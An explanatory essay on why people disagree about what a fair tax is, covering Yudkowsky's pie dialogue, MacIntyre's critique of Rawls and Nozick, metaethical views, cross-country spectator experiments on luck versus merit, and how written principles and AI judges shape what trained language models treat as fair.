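Most people would object that they are arguing about taxes, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that speakers often don't know what kind of argument they are having, and that an argument about a word can be important. But suppose the citizens agreed to call the egalitarian's standard "fair" and Nozick's "rightful." The entitlement theorist might be content if the official then chose the rightful scheme, and would feel cheated if the official kept choosing the fair one. He cares about which standard guides the decision, and he needs the word "fair" only while the decision depends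 on it.

### Three travellers and a pie

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, imagined three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who find a blueberry pie in a forest at the same time. They agree to divide it fairly. Yancy thinks this means a third each. Zaire is hungry and says it would be fair for him to get half and the others a quarter each.

Xannon suggests settling the matter by giving everyone's opinion equal weight. Since Xannon, like Yancy, favors equal thirds, the average of the three proposals gives Zaire 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each. Zaire objects that Yancy's theory shouldn't count double just because two people hold it. Yancy objects that dividing the pie equally already took Zaire's interests into account, and that averaging rewards Zaire for being selfish. A reader noticed that Zaire could raise his share to 20/36 by demanding the whole pie, though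 the other two could cancel his advantage by making equally greedy demands.

Xannon thinks the point of fairness is to let people agree instead of fighting. Yancy replies that people can agree to something unfair. If everyone grew up believing men should get twice as much pie as women, nobody would complain about the division, but it would still be wrong. Xannon asks where fairness could exist if not in people's minds.

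Zaire thinks morality is nothing but conflicting desires. If two monkeys want the same banana, one will get it and the other will complain about morality. Xannon answers with the example of a murderer and a victim in a dark alley. Their desires conflict, but a passerby will side with the victim, because only the victim can give a stranger a reason to help. This is a good reply to Zaire, but it doesn't help much with Ana and Ben, because each of them can give a reason that many strangers will accept.

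Later, Zaire uses Chalmers's test to dismiss talk of fairness as just a way to get more pie. If "fair" only means "equal," Zaire argues, Yancy should say "equal," and then it will be obvious that Yancy wants equal slices, Zaire wants half, and there is nothing more to discuss. Xannon asks why, in that case, anyone would talk about fairness. Zaire answers that they all share the same delusion, but can't say what the delusion is.

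The dialogue ends without a winner. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, said in the comments that it was a response to people who ask who decides what a "friendly" AI is. He had already proposed that such an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

In 2012, Yudkowsky returned to the pie in *By Which It May Be Judged* and sided with Yancy. Nobody baked this pie or arrived first, so with nothing else to consider, fairness means dividing it into three equal shares. He thought defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair was circular, because somebody who didn't already know the word would learn nothing from it. We understand the definition only because we already have some idea of fairness, just as we have an idea of numbers before anyone states the axioms of arithmetic.

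He also listed three things that could be going on when people disagree about fairness in more complicated cases. All three can happen with the tax schemes:

- **A mistake in applying a shared standard.** A follower of Rawls looks at the wrong column and picks the moderate tax.
- **A mistake about the facts.** Someone rejects the high tax because he thinks it would leave Ben with 50 instead of 65.
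- **Different standards under the same name.** One citizen compares incomes and another asks how people got their money.

Yudkowsky described the last case as "just different people wanting different things," but it can be hard to know when a disagreement is of this kind. He allowed that people may have only a rough idea of their own standard, so two citizens who seem to have different standards may both be trying to work out the same one.

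The pie is also an unusually easy case. Nobody made or owned it, so a follower of Nozick can accept equal slices and still reject equal incomes. One reader asked what would be fair if all three travellers had been poisoned and only a whole pie could cure anyone. Under Yudkowsky's view, drawing lots would be fair. If only Zaire had been poisoned, many people who had favored equal slices would give him the whole pie.

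### Fair according to whom?

Some readers of the 2012 essay objected that "fair" depends on the person, as "delicious" does. Licorice is delicious to some people and not to others. According to one critic, Yancy's idea of fairness is to split windfalls equally by weight and Zaire's is to split them by desire, and Yudkowsky had given Zaire no reason to switch.

A defender replied that we can ask what Zaire calls fair, but that this is a question about how Zaire uses the word. If a child uses "plus" to mean "times," it doesn't follow that two plus three is six according to the child. Disagreement also doesn't show that fairness depends on the observer. People disagree about whether the earth is more than 6,000 years old, but nobody concludes that its age differs from person to person.

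The critic answered that people change their behavior to avoid being unfair, so somebody who announces that "fairness" refers to his own rule puts pressure on everyone who follows a different one. Calling a set of axioms "Euclidean geometry", the critic said, gives nobody power over anyone else. Another reader distinguished fairness from taste. People can decorate their own homes as they like, but a society has to divide its resources somehow, so its members need to discuss how to do it fairly. This explains why we argue more about fairness than about taste, but it doesn't prove that the argument has a right answer.

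The defender and the critic argued at length about whether fairness was subjective, but much of the argument was about the word "subjective." The defender then asked whether the critic's real complaint was that Yudkowsky had treated an ambiguous word as if it had only one meaning, and the critic said it was. They could now agree that Yancy's rule gives each traveller a third, but this still gave Zaire no reason to follow the rule.

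Science 2.0's *LessWrong, Morality and Logic* defends most of Yudkowsky's argument against a response by Wei Dai, who thought the comparison with mathematics failed. Once mathematicians have checked a proof, they don't expect to find an equally good proof of the opposite, but in ethics people regularly answer one good argument with another and have no agreed way to check which works.

### MacIntyre on Rawls and Nozick

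The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had made a similar complaint in *After Virtue* (1981), using this dispute as an example. He describes a man, A, who has saved to buy a small house and send his children to college, and finds that rising taxes threaten his plans. A thinks this is unjust because he earned the money. Another person, B, thinks the distribution of wealth and opportunity is arbitrary, and supports taxes that would help the poor. A believes that people's rights to what they have acquired limit how much the state may redistribute, while B believes that the principles of just distribution limit what people may acquire.

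MacIntyre thought that Rawls had given B's position a philosophical theory and that Nozick had done the same for A's. Chow's *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes him as saying that Rawls starts from "a principle of equality with respect to needs" and Nozick from one of equality with respect to entitlement. Each philosopher's conclusions may follow from his premises, so we would have to choose between the premises. That would require a standard for weighing Ben's need against Ana's entitlement. MacIntyre thought that modern societies have no such standard, and he therefore called the premises incommensurable.

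MacIntyre also noticed that A and B both appeal to desert, while neither Rawls nor Nozick gives it a fundamental role. A thinks he deserves what he earned, and B thinks the poor don't deserve their poverty. MacIntyre explained the difference by arguing that desert makes sense only in a community whose members share an idea of what they are trying to achieve together. Members of an orchestra, for example, can say who deserves a solo because they agree on what good playing is.

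MacIntyre made the same point about morality as a whole. If you are going to the post office, you ought to turn right at the light, but if we don't know where you are going, we can't tell you where to turn. MacIntyre believed that people once understood moral advice as depending in this way on the purpose of a human life, and that early modern thinkers gave up the idea of such a purpose but kept the word "ought." Bernard Williams, reviewing a later book of MacIntyre's for the London Review of Books, compared the result to a pile of ruins from more than one building.

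### Replies to MacIntyre

In *Utopias and the Art of the Possible*, Chappell (2008) questions whether societies were ever less divided, and argues that classical Athens was as divided as any modern country. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates and Callicles disagree about whether pleasure is the good and about what would count as a good argument that it is. Chappell adds that having ideas from many sources can be an advantage, and quotes Williams as saying that our problem is having too few ethical ideas, not too many.

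MacIntyre (2008), in *What More Needs to Be Said?*, answered that he had never denied these earlier conflicts. He thinks modern disputes are peculiar because people appeal to an impersonal standard when they obviously have no hope of persuading their opponents. That may be true of many arguments about taxes, but it isn't clear that his remedy would help. *After Virtue* contains five incompatible lists of the virtues, from Homer, Aristotle, the New Testament, Jane Austen and Benjamin Franklin. Chow thinks a shared purpose at least gives members of a community something to appeal to, but that MacIntyre has no satisfactory answer for two communities with different purposes. Followers of Rawls and Nozick in the same country have much the same problem.

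A different reply is that MacIntyre misunderstands how we justify moral principles. He assumes that an argument leads back to a first premise, so two people with different first premises can only repeat them. Rawls instead compared general principles with judgments about particular cases, and revised whichever seemed less secure until they fitted together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. Gillis, in *Justice as Fairness Modified*, argues that Rawls and Nozick can be compared by this method, and that a modified version of Rawls's theory fits better with our other moral and factual beliefs.

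Nozick wrote that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge thirsty people whatever he likes. A follower of Rawls can ask why desperate need limits ownership there but not in a city where poor people can't afford medicine. Nozick's answer relied on the limit he had borrowed from Locke, which he thought free markets easily satisfied. We can question that answer without sharing his premises.

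But two people who start with different judgments may reach different reflective equilibria. A reviewer of Rawls in The New York Review of Books observed that Rawls's argument presupposes an underlying consistency in our beliefs about justice. Suppose that, after thinking about every case, one citizen remains certain that Ana may keep what she earned honestly even when Ben needs help, and another remains equally certain that she may not. Reflective equilibrium can expose conflicts among each citizen's own beliefs, but it may not resolve their disagreement.

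Rawls and Nozick also have more in common than MacIntyre's description suggests. Both condemn slavery even if it raises total income, and Rawls agreed that people are entitled to what they earn under fair rules, so he didn't think history was irrelevant. In *MacIntyre and Kovesi on the Nature of Moral Concepts*, Ewin and Tapper (2012) argue that people couldn't recognize their differences as differences without some shared concepts. They discuss the philosopher Julius Kovesi's test for what someone is looking for, which is to see what he accepts as a substitute. If somebody who can't find any flowers buys chocolates instead, he was looking for a gift, but if he buys ribbons, he was looking for a decoration.

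Suppose that, instead of paying a tax, Ana freely gave Ben 25 each year, leaving her with 95 and him with 65. Under entitlement theory, nobody would have any reason to complain. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick stressed that he ruled out only forcing people to help others, not their choosing to help. A follower of Rawls would be glad that Ben had 65, but would worry that Ana could stop paying whenever she liked. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the state may force Ana to provide the money and whether Ben's income should depend on her generosity, but not about whether it is good for Ben to have more. Ewin and Tapper accept that some moral problems may be insoluble, and this could still be one of them.

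Nozick's career is evidence that arguments can move people from one side to the other. In his preface, he recalled that he had at first found libertarian views callous and had become convinced of them only reluctantly. In 1989, he wrote that the position he had once defended now seemed to him seriously inadequate. MacIntyre could say that Nozick had merely exchanged one set of premises for another, but that would make his initial reluctance hard to explain.

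Finally, MacIntyre's critics can say, as Gallie's did, that an endless dispute may still have an answer. Chappell, following the philosopher Stephen Mulhall, asks why we should expect proof in ethics to be as compelling as proof in science. Someone who denies that there are mountains on the moon is incompetent at astronomy, but in ethics people can always question the standard as well as the calculation. Special pleading also keeps arguments going, especially when the parties have money at stake. These points explain why people might go on disagreeing about a question that has a right answer, but they don't show that the question about Ana and Ben has one.

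### What kind of disagreement is it?

The answer depends partly on what people do when they call something fair, and philosophers have three main accounts.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If the high tax is fair, people who deny it are wrong, even if they form a majority. This matches the way people usually argue. It also explains why the egalitarian and the entitlement theorist still disagree after they stop using the word, because they have different beliefs about what the official ought to do. The hardest case for a realist is two citizens who disagree even though they are equally well informed and impartial and their beliefs are equally coherent. The realist has to say that at least one of them is mistaken, even if nobody can find the mistake.

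A relativist thinks that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, which may belong to a person or a culture. On this view, the high tax is fair by Rawls's standard and unfair by Nozick's, just as a car can be moving relative to the road but not relative to its driver. Relativists can easily explain why the dispute lasts, but it is harder for them to explain why it is a dispute, because two people don't contradict each other if one says the car is moving relative to the road and the other says it isn't moving relative to the driver. Plunkett and Sundell offer relativists an answer, which is that the citizens could be arguing over which standard to use. But a relativist then has to say whether one standard is really better to use or only better relative to a further standard.

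Expressivists think that someone who calls a tax fair is mainly expressing an attitude toward it, such as approval, rather than describing it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who defended an early version called emotivism, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends who want to have dinner together may agree on every fact about the restaurants and still disagree about where to go, because one wants music and the other doesn't. The citizens similarly accept the same table of incomes but want different schemes, and their attitudes conflict because the official can choose only one.

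MacIntyre thought emotivism was wrong about what moral words mean but right about how modern people use them. Gillis objects that he separates meaning from use too sharply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* calls the society he described a "culture of emotivism," where people use objective-sounding moral language to manipulate one another. MacIntyre wasn't recommending this, and a review of *After Virtue* in The New York Review of Books presented the book as an attack on phrases like "true for me."

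Expressivists also have to explain how arguments that use the word "fair" can be valid. For example, this argument is valid: if the high tax is fair, the official should choose it; the high tax is fair; so the official should choose it. Someone who accepts the first premise may disapprove of the high tax, so "fair" can't be expressing approval there. But if "fair" expresses approval in the second premise, its meaning changes between the premises and the argument is no longer valid. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, and expressivists have developed elaborate theories to solve it.

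Any of these accounts is compatible with any of the four schemes. A realist can believe that justice requires equal incomes or that it forbids redistribution, and an expressivist can approve of either. Argument can still have a point if expressivism is true. Stevenson thought attitudes often depend on beliefs, so new facts can end a disagreement in attitude. If one friend objects to a restaurant with music only because he expects the music to be loud, he may change his mind when he learns that the restaurant has a quiet pianist. The four citizens can't settle their dispute this way, because they already accept the same figures.

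## Do ordinary people hold different standards of fairness, or different beliefs about the facts?

Unlike the four citizens, voters don't start from an agreed set of figures. One voter may want to tax the rich because she thinks everyone should have a similar income, and another because she thinks most fortunes come from inheritance and connections. Both would give the same answer in a poll about the tax, but if they learned that the rich had earned their money through hard work, the second voter might stop supporting it and the first would not. To find out what standards people hold, researchers have to give everyone the same facts. Economists do this by asking people to divide real money and telling them where it came from.

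### Dividing money between strangers

In 2007, the Norwegian economist Alexander Cappelen and three colleagues published the experiment that began this line of research. They asked students to invest money and assigned each one a rate of return the student couldn't influence. They then paired the students and asked each one to divide the pair's combined earnings. Suppose one student invested $20 and got back $80, while the other invested $10 and got back $10, so they have $90 to divide. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, distinguish three views about how to divide it.

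| View | What may justify a larger share | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Nothing | $45 | $45 |
| Meritocratic | Choices | $60 | $30 |
| Libertarian | Choices and luck | $80 | $10 |

The meritocrat ignores the rates of return and divides the $90 in proportion to the investments, so the first student gets $60.

Each student's proposal had a 50 percent chance of taking effect, so everyone had a reason to ask for more than they thought fair. The researchers used a statistical model to separate selfishness from views about fairness, and found a substantial number of students with each of the three views.

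A spectator experiment avoids this problem, because an uninvolved person decides how to divide real money between two others. The economist James Konow tried this with students in Los Angeles in 2000, and most of them divided the money roughly in proportion to what each person had produced. In the version economists now use most, two workers do a small task online, and one gets a bonus of a few dollars while the other gets nothing. Some spectators learn that a lottery decided who got the bonus, and others learn that it went to the more productive worker. A spectator can leave the money where it is or move some of it to the other worker. Egalitarians share the bonus equally in both cases. Meritocrats share it equally after a lottery but let a more productive worker have more. Libertarians leave the money where it is in both cases.

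In most of these studies, each spectator makes only one decision, so the researchers can't tell which view a particular person holds. Instead, they estimate the share of people who hold each view by comparing groups. Suppose 30 percent of spectators in one group split the bonus equally when it had gone to the more productive worker, and 25 percent in a second group leave the gap alone when the bonus had gone to a lottery winner. The researchers would count 30 percent of the population as egalitarians, 25 percent as libertarians and the remaining 45 percent as meritocrats. This assumes that anyone who accepts inequality due to luck would also accept inequality due to productivity.

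### Libertarians who may disagree with Nozick

These experiments use "libertarian" more narrowly than political philosophy does, to describe a spectator who leaves the initial gap alone, whatever caused it. A follower of Nozick's entitlement theory would first ask what the workers had agreed to. If the researchers promised the $6 to the lottery winner, the spectator has no right to take it. If both workers accepted the job knowing that a stranger would set their pay, any division the stranger chooses is just. A spectator might also leave the gap alone because he dislikes meddling, without holding any theory of property.

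The other two labels are also broad. A follower of Rawls's difference principle would give each worker half the bonus, because that gives the poorer worker as much as possible, so the experiment would classify him as an egalitarian along with someone who wants equal incomes whatever the consequences. Meritocrats could believe in market desert or effort desert, because the more productive worker may have tried harder or may just be quicker at the task. So the experiments can show how many people distinguish luck from performance, but not how many agree with a particular philosopher.

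### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published it in September 2026. Each spectator had three options. The researchers measured inequality by dividing the gap between the two workers by their total, which gives 1 if one worker has everything and 0 if they have the same. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the options and the worldwide averages from the working paper.

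| Who got the bonus | Options | Average inequality |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0; $4.50 and $1.50; $3 and $3 | 0.366 |
| The more productive worker | $6 and $0; $4.50 and $1.50; $3 and $3 | 0.678 |
| The winner of a lottery, with half of any transfer lost | $6 and $0; $3.60 and $1.20; $2 and $2 | 0.417 |

Average inequality rose by 0.31 when productivity instead of luck decided who got the bonus. It rose by only 0.05 when sharing equally meant losing a third of the money. The source of inequality therefore mattered about six times as much as the cost of redistribution. That cost had little effect on most of these spectators, although economists often treat lost output as the main reason to accept inequality.

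The cost of redistribution can matter more to people with different training. In a 2025 experiment, MBA students allowed an average inequality of 0.43 when luck decided who earned the money and 0.62 when performance did. In representative American samples, the figures were about 0.36 and 0.56. The groups differed more in their response to cost. Making redistribution costly raised the inequality the students allowed by 0.20, whereas a similar cost had no statistically significant effect on a representative American sample. MBA students may later set other people's pay, and many of them seem to give more weight to the total amount of money than their future employees do.

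The popularity of each view varies widely by country. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, more than 60 percent of people in Northern Europe and North America are meritocrats, while egalitarians make up more than 45 percent in some African and Latin American countries. Meritocrats are rare in China and India. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study, says that most people in both countries opposed redistributing gains from luck. It describes the meritocratic view as typical of richer, more equal and more individualistic democracies.

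Il Sole 24 Ore counts about half of spectators worldwide as meritocrats, 30 percent as egalitarians and just under 20 percent as libertarians. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the average inequality of 0.366 after a lottery. Since inequality can't exceed 1, that average means more than a third of spectators left at least some inequality in place. The newspaper may have counted as libertarians only those who left the winner the full $6. That might also explain why it says only 35 to 40 percent of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality due to luck, while the press release reports a majority in China.

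In an earlier experiment comparing the United States with Norway, Americans allowed more inequality than Norwegians, whether the bonus depended on luck or productivity. Almås and colleagues report that the two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, contrary to the common explanation that Americans believe more strongly in merit. The United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. Since all the spectators had the same information about the workers, different beliefs about who had earned the money can't easily explain this result.

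Norwegian adults were also far more inclined than adults in Shanghai to give two children the same amount for the same task. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 6,000 adults decided what to do after both children had completed the task but only one had received money.

### How people come to hold a standard

Some people's standards change as they grow up. In one Norwegian study, most fifth graders were egalitarians, but from seventh grade onward most pupils were meritocrats. Brain development or years of getting grades could explain this shift. Fifteen-year-olds whose parents had little education and low incomes were more likely than others to divide earnings equally, although they were no more or less selfish when their own money was at stake.

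Other experiments give clearer evidence about causes. Researchers in the United States randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a program for their parents or a control group. More than two years later, the preschool children were more egalitarian than the control group. In a laboratory experiment, people who had just lost a tournament redistributed more to other losers. If one defeat can change how people divide money, the three types probably aren't fixed traits.

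Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats (the correlation with income per person is 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Almås and colleagues suggest that people may come to approve of the institutions they live under, or they may build institutions that match what they already think is fair. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Two standards in one questionnaire

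Psychologists have instead asked people how far they agree with general statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire originally measured five moral concerns, including fairness. American liberals tended to score slightly higher on fairness than conservatives, which could suggest that conservatives care less about being fair.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), developed a second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They replaced fairness with two separate concerns, equality and proportionality. People who score high on equality agree, for example, that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, while those who score high on proportionality agree that hardworking people should end up with more.

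The older scale hid the difference by combining answers to different kinds of statements into one score. One statement said that it was wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, which appeals mainly to people who value equality. Another said that the most important principle for lawmakers should be to ensure that everyone is treated fairly. People who want equal incomes and people who want no tax can both agree with that statement, because they can interpret "fairly" differently. When Atari and colleagues gave people both questionnaires, the old fairness score correlated modestly with equality (0.33) and more weakly with proportionality (0.20).

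On average across 19 countries, people who scored high on equality were slightly more likely to score high on proportionality too. The correlation averaged 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. So the two concerns aren't opposite ends of one scale. A person can want hard workers to earn more and also want a smaller gap between rich and poor, as supporters of a moderate tax often do.

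Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality made its link with politics clearer. Among people with the same scores on the other concerns, each additional point on the five-point equality scale went with a self-placement 0.57 points further left, on average, on a ten-point political scale, and each additional point on proportionality with one 0.30 points further right. People at both political extremes scored somewhat higher on equality and lower on proportionality than a straight line would predict.

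The result for proportionality is also less secure than the one for equality. In a US study with two samples, conservatives and liberals differed on proportionality in only one. Valuing proportionality also doesn't seem to make people oppose redistribution. In a mostly American sample, Atari and colleagues found that support for redistribution had a correlation of 0.56 with valuing equality but −0.10 with valuing proportionality, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This makes sense if people who want rewards to match contributions disagree about whether rewards already do.

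### The same standard and opposite votes

Suppose two citizens are meritocrats who accept income gaps caused by merit but object to gaps caused by luck. One thinks Ana earns three times as much as Ben because she trained longer and works more carefully. The other thinks she earns more because her uncle found her the job. The first will probably oppose taxing Ana to help Ben, and the second will probably support it, even though they share the same standard of fairness.

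Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, use a simple model to show how standards, beliefs and self-interest could combine. Everyone pays the same tax rate, and the government divides the revenue equally. The rate a voter prefers is:

preferred rate = fair rate + (average income − own income) ÷ weight on fairness

The fair rate is 100 percent for an egalitarian and zero for a libertarian. For a meritocrat, it depends on beliefs and falls as they attribute more of the inequality to merit. The rest of the formula represents self-interest, which matters less the more weight a voter puts on fairness.

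With no tax, Ana has 120, Ben has 40 and the average is 80. Suppose both think a tax rate of 30 percent is fair and put a weight of 400 on fairness. Ana then prefers 20 percent and Ben prefers 40 percent. Suppose instead that both are meritocrats but hold different beliefs. Ana thinks luck explains little of the gap and considers 10 percent fair, while Ben thinks luck explains most of it and considers 50 percent fair. Ana then wants no tax and Ben wants 60 percent, although they share a standard of fairness and care about it equally. The model leaves out the fall in production that higher taxes cause in the original example.

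For a long time, economists explained such disagreements mainly by differences in beliefs. In an influential 2005 model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos, everyone is a meritocrat. Americans expect effort to pay off, so they work hard and vote for low taxes, and effort then does explain much of who gets rich. Europeans expect luck to matter more, so they work less and vote for high taxes, and luck then explains more of the remaining differences in income. Each belief becomes true in the society that holds it. The model shows how two societies with the same standard of fairness could end up with different tax systems, but it can't explain why Americans and Norwegians divided the same bonus differently.

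People disagree about the facts. In the US survey by Harrs and Sterba, 68 percent thought hard work was the main route to success, but about 60 percent thought most poor people were poor because of bad luck or an unfair society. At least a quarter must have believed both. A politician might conclude that these people opposed redistribution after asking them only about success, or that they supported it after asking only about poverty.

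Worldwide, people attribute more inequality to luck than to merit. The 60-country study asked whether the rich were richer because they had worked harder, had greater abilities, had more luck, or came from families that gave them better opportunities, among other reasons. Hard work and ability got the least agreement, and family opportunities got the most.

Beliefs can also be self-serving. People with higher incomes and more education are less likely to think the rich got rich by being selfish, perhaps because they would rather not think this about themselves. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) found more support for redistribution in countries where people were more likely to blame inequality on selfishness. Some of these beliefs may be accurate, since people blame selfishness more in countries with more corruption.

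### How much does each explain?

To compare standards with beliefs, Harrs and Sterba had 1,975 Americans make both decisions, one after a lottery and one after a test of productivity, with $4 at stake each time. Based on these decisions, they classified 11.9 percent as egalitarians, 49.7 percent as meritocrats and 5.3 percent as libertarians. The remaining 33.1 percent fitted none of the three definitions. All participants also answered questions about the causes of wealth and poverty, and about policies such as universal health care and higher unemployment benefits.

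Egalitarians supported redistribution most and libertarians least. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, about twice the difference between the highest and lowest income groups. It shrank to 0.53 when the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds and beliefs about merit, and to 0.35 when they also accounted for whether people placed themselves on the left or the right. The last figure may understate the effect of standards of fairness, because people's views about fairness may be part of why they are on the left or the right.

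Beliefs divided meritocrats over redistribution at least as much as standards of fairness divided egalitarians and libertarians. The quarter of meritocrats who believed most strongly in luck supported redistribution about as much as egalitarians did, while the quarter who believed most strongly in merit opposed it at least as much as libertarians did. Among people with incomes below $75,000, these two groups of meritocrats were 1.18 standard deviations apart in their support for redistribution, compared with 0.84 for egalitarians and libertarians. The figures for people with higher incomes were almost the same.

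The three types explained only 4.1 percent of the variation in support for redistribution. Adding beliefs, and allowing their effect to differ by type, raised the figure to about 22 percent. So beliefs explain considerably more of the disagreement among Americans as a whole than standards do, though most of it remains unexplained. Egalitarians and libertarians are far apart, but they made up only 17 percent of the sample, so standards explain little overall. The balance could be quite different in a country with few meritocrats.

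Two decisions also measure a person's standard of fairness only roughly. About 500 people took part twice, roughly a year and a half apart, and using both of their classifications instead of one raised the share of variation that types explained from between 5 and 6 percent to about 9 percent. The survey also can't show whether people favor high taxes because they believe the rich were lucky, or came to believe it because they already favored high taxes.

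Beliefs about merit mattered for all three types, although they would have mattered only for meritocrats if the types were accurate descriptions. They mattered about 43 percent less for egalitarians than for meritocrats, and no less for libertarians. Libertarians had left a $4 gap alone whatever had caused it, but they still cared why the rich were rich when they answered questions about government policy. Harrs and Sterba suggest that libertarians may think a few dollars aren't worth interfering over, or may accept the luck of a single lottery but object to the lasting advantage of being born into the right family.

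Meritocrats also disagreed about standards. All shared the $4 equally after a lottery, but when one worker had been more productive, some gave the less productive worker nothing and others gave as much as $1.50. Those who wanted larger rewards for productivity supported less redistribution, even among meritocrats with similar beliefs about luck. Two people can therefore agree that merit justifies inequality and on how much merit there is, but still disagree about whether Ana should have 100 or 70.

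Harrs and Sterba repeated the analysis with survey data from 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium. These respondents divided imaginary money, and the policies included taxes on wealth and inheritance. The main results were similar. Standards of fairness and beliefs about the facts also mattered among people on the left and right, and among those with high and low incomes, which counts against the idea that fairness is mainly a concern of the left or of the well-off.

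Across the 60 countries, Almås and colleagues likewise found that fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality both mattered for attitudes to policy, while concern about the cost of redistribution mattered less. New facts might therefore change a meritocrat's vote, as with the citizen who learned that most of Ana's income was rent from inherited land.

### Small sums, few options and translated words

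The experiments are better evidence that people distinguish luck from merit than that they would accept a large fall in national income, because the sums are small. Nobody's livelihood depends on a bonus of $4 or $6. A spectator who takes $3 from a lottery winner doesn't upset any plans, and the winner probably hadn't started to think of the money as hers, whereas a tax on Ana takes money every year that she may have counted on when she bought a house. Similarly, a spectator who destroys $2 to make two strangers equal might hesitate to make a whole country a third poorer for the sake of equality.

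The results also depend on which options people have. In the 60-country study, a spectator who thought $4 and $2 was the fairest division had to choose either $4.50 and $1.50 or $3 each. In one Norwegian study, 15-year-olds could only divide the earnings equally or leave them as they were, so the researchers couldn't separate meritocrats from libertarians. Harrs and Sterba let people move any amount in steps of 10 cents, and a third of them fitted none of the three types. A person who moves $1 in both cases, for instance, accepts some inequality from luck but not all of it. When the researchers instead estimated the shares by subtraction, using only each person's first decision, the shares of egalitarians and libertarians were each 3 to 4 percentage points higher, which is a large difference for libertarians because they were only about 5 percent to begin with.

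"Merit" in these experiments may mean something different from what it means in an argument about taxes. The spectators in the American study knew which worker had been more productive, but not how the researchers had measured productivity. If one worker completed 51 lines of the task and the other 50, someone who knew the scores and believed in rewards proportional to output would divide the money almost equally, while someone who knew only which worker did better might give that worker all of it.

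An advantage of having spectators divide money rather than answer questions is that they don't have to use the word "fair." The researchers supply it when they interpret the choice. Surveys often ask directly whether the differences between rich and poor are unfair, so translators have to find an equivalent. German, for example, uses *fair*, borrowed from English, alongside *gerecht*, which is closer to "just." A German respondent might find a salary *fair* because the employer kept to the rules, but think it isn't *gerecht* that nurses earn so little.

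Atari and colleagues had bilingual researchers check every translation, and tested whether people in different countries responded to the statements in similar ways. The statements about equality and proportionality met the usual statistical standard. But Japanese respondents had the lowest average scores on equality, proportionality, care, loyalty and authority. Either they care less about nearly everything, or they are more reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well. A low score for equality in Japan is therefore weak evidence that Japanese voters would accept more inequality than anyone else.

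## What does an AI model do when it is told to be fair?

Suppose the official gives an AI model the table of schemes and asks it to choose the fair one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. That writing includes arguments like Rawls's and Nozick's, so a model that could only predict text might produce either kind of argument. Developers therefore train models further to give the answers they want. They can write principles for the model to follow or ask people to rate its answers. Either way, someone or something has to decide which answers are fair.

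### From a written principle to a trained model

An AI constitution is a document of written principles that developers use to train a model and to judge its answers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced the method in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe two phases. In the first, a model criticizes and rewrites answers:

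1. Developers start with a model that follows instructions, even harmful ones.
2. They give it requests that are likely to produce bad answers, and collect what it writes.
3. A separate copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of one principle, which the developers' software draws at random.
4. The original model revises the answer to meet the criticism. Steps 3 and 4 repeat several times, each time with a new principle.
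5. Developers train a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.

In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers. A judge, also an AI model, picks the answer in each pair that better follows a randomly drawn principle. Reinforcement learning then makes the new model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge picked.

Suppose the principle is "choose the fairer answer" and the request is about Ana and Ben. The first draft recommends no tax, because Ana's buyers paid her freely. The critic could object that the draft ignores Ben's needs, and the revision might then recommend the high tax, but the critic could also find nothing wrong. If the draft had recommended equal incomes, the critic might have objected that this takes half of what Ana earned. In the second phase, the judge may have to compare an answer that favors the high tax with one that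 favors no tax, with only the instruction to pick the fairer one.

The meaning of "fair" can therefore enter when people word the principle, when the critic identifies what is wrong with an answer, when the reviser decides how to fix it, and when the judge chooses between two answers. The last step, reinforcement, adds no interpretation and strengthens whatever the judge preferred. If the judge usually prefers redistribution, the trained model will tend to recommend it. If the judge usually prefers to leave earnings alone, the trained model will tend to recommend that instead, even though the constitution is the same. Developers who write "be fair" are like Dworkin's parent who tells the children not to treat others unfairly, except that one AI model works out the conception of fairness and another is trained on it.

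### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues tested how consistently AI judges apply such principles, using 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution, published in May 2023. The rules were instructions for comparing two answers, so the researchers rewrote each as a requirement for a single answer, starting with the words "Your response must." The judges were five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: two from Alibaba, two from Google and one from Meta. Each judge read real conversations between a person and a chatbot and said whether the chatbot's reply complied with the rule. The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and applied the five rules they disagreed on most to 5,000.

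The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges says yes, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two, the most they can disagree.

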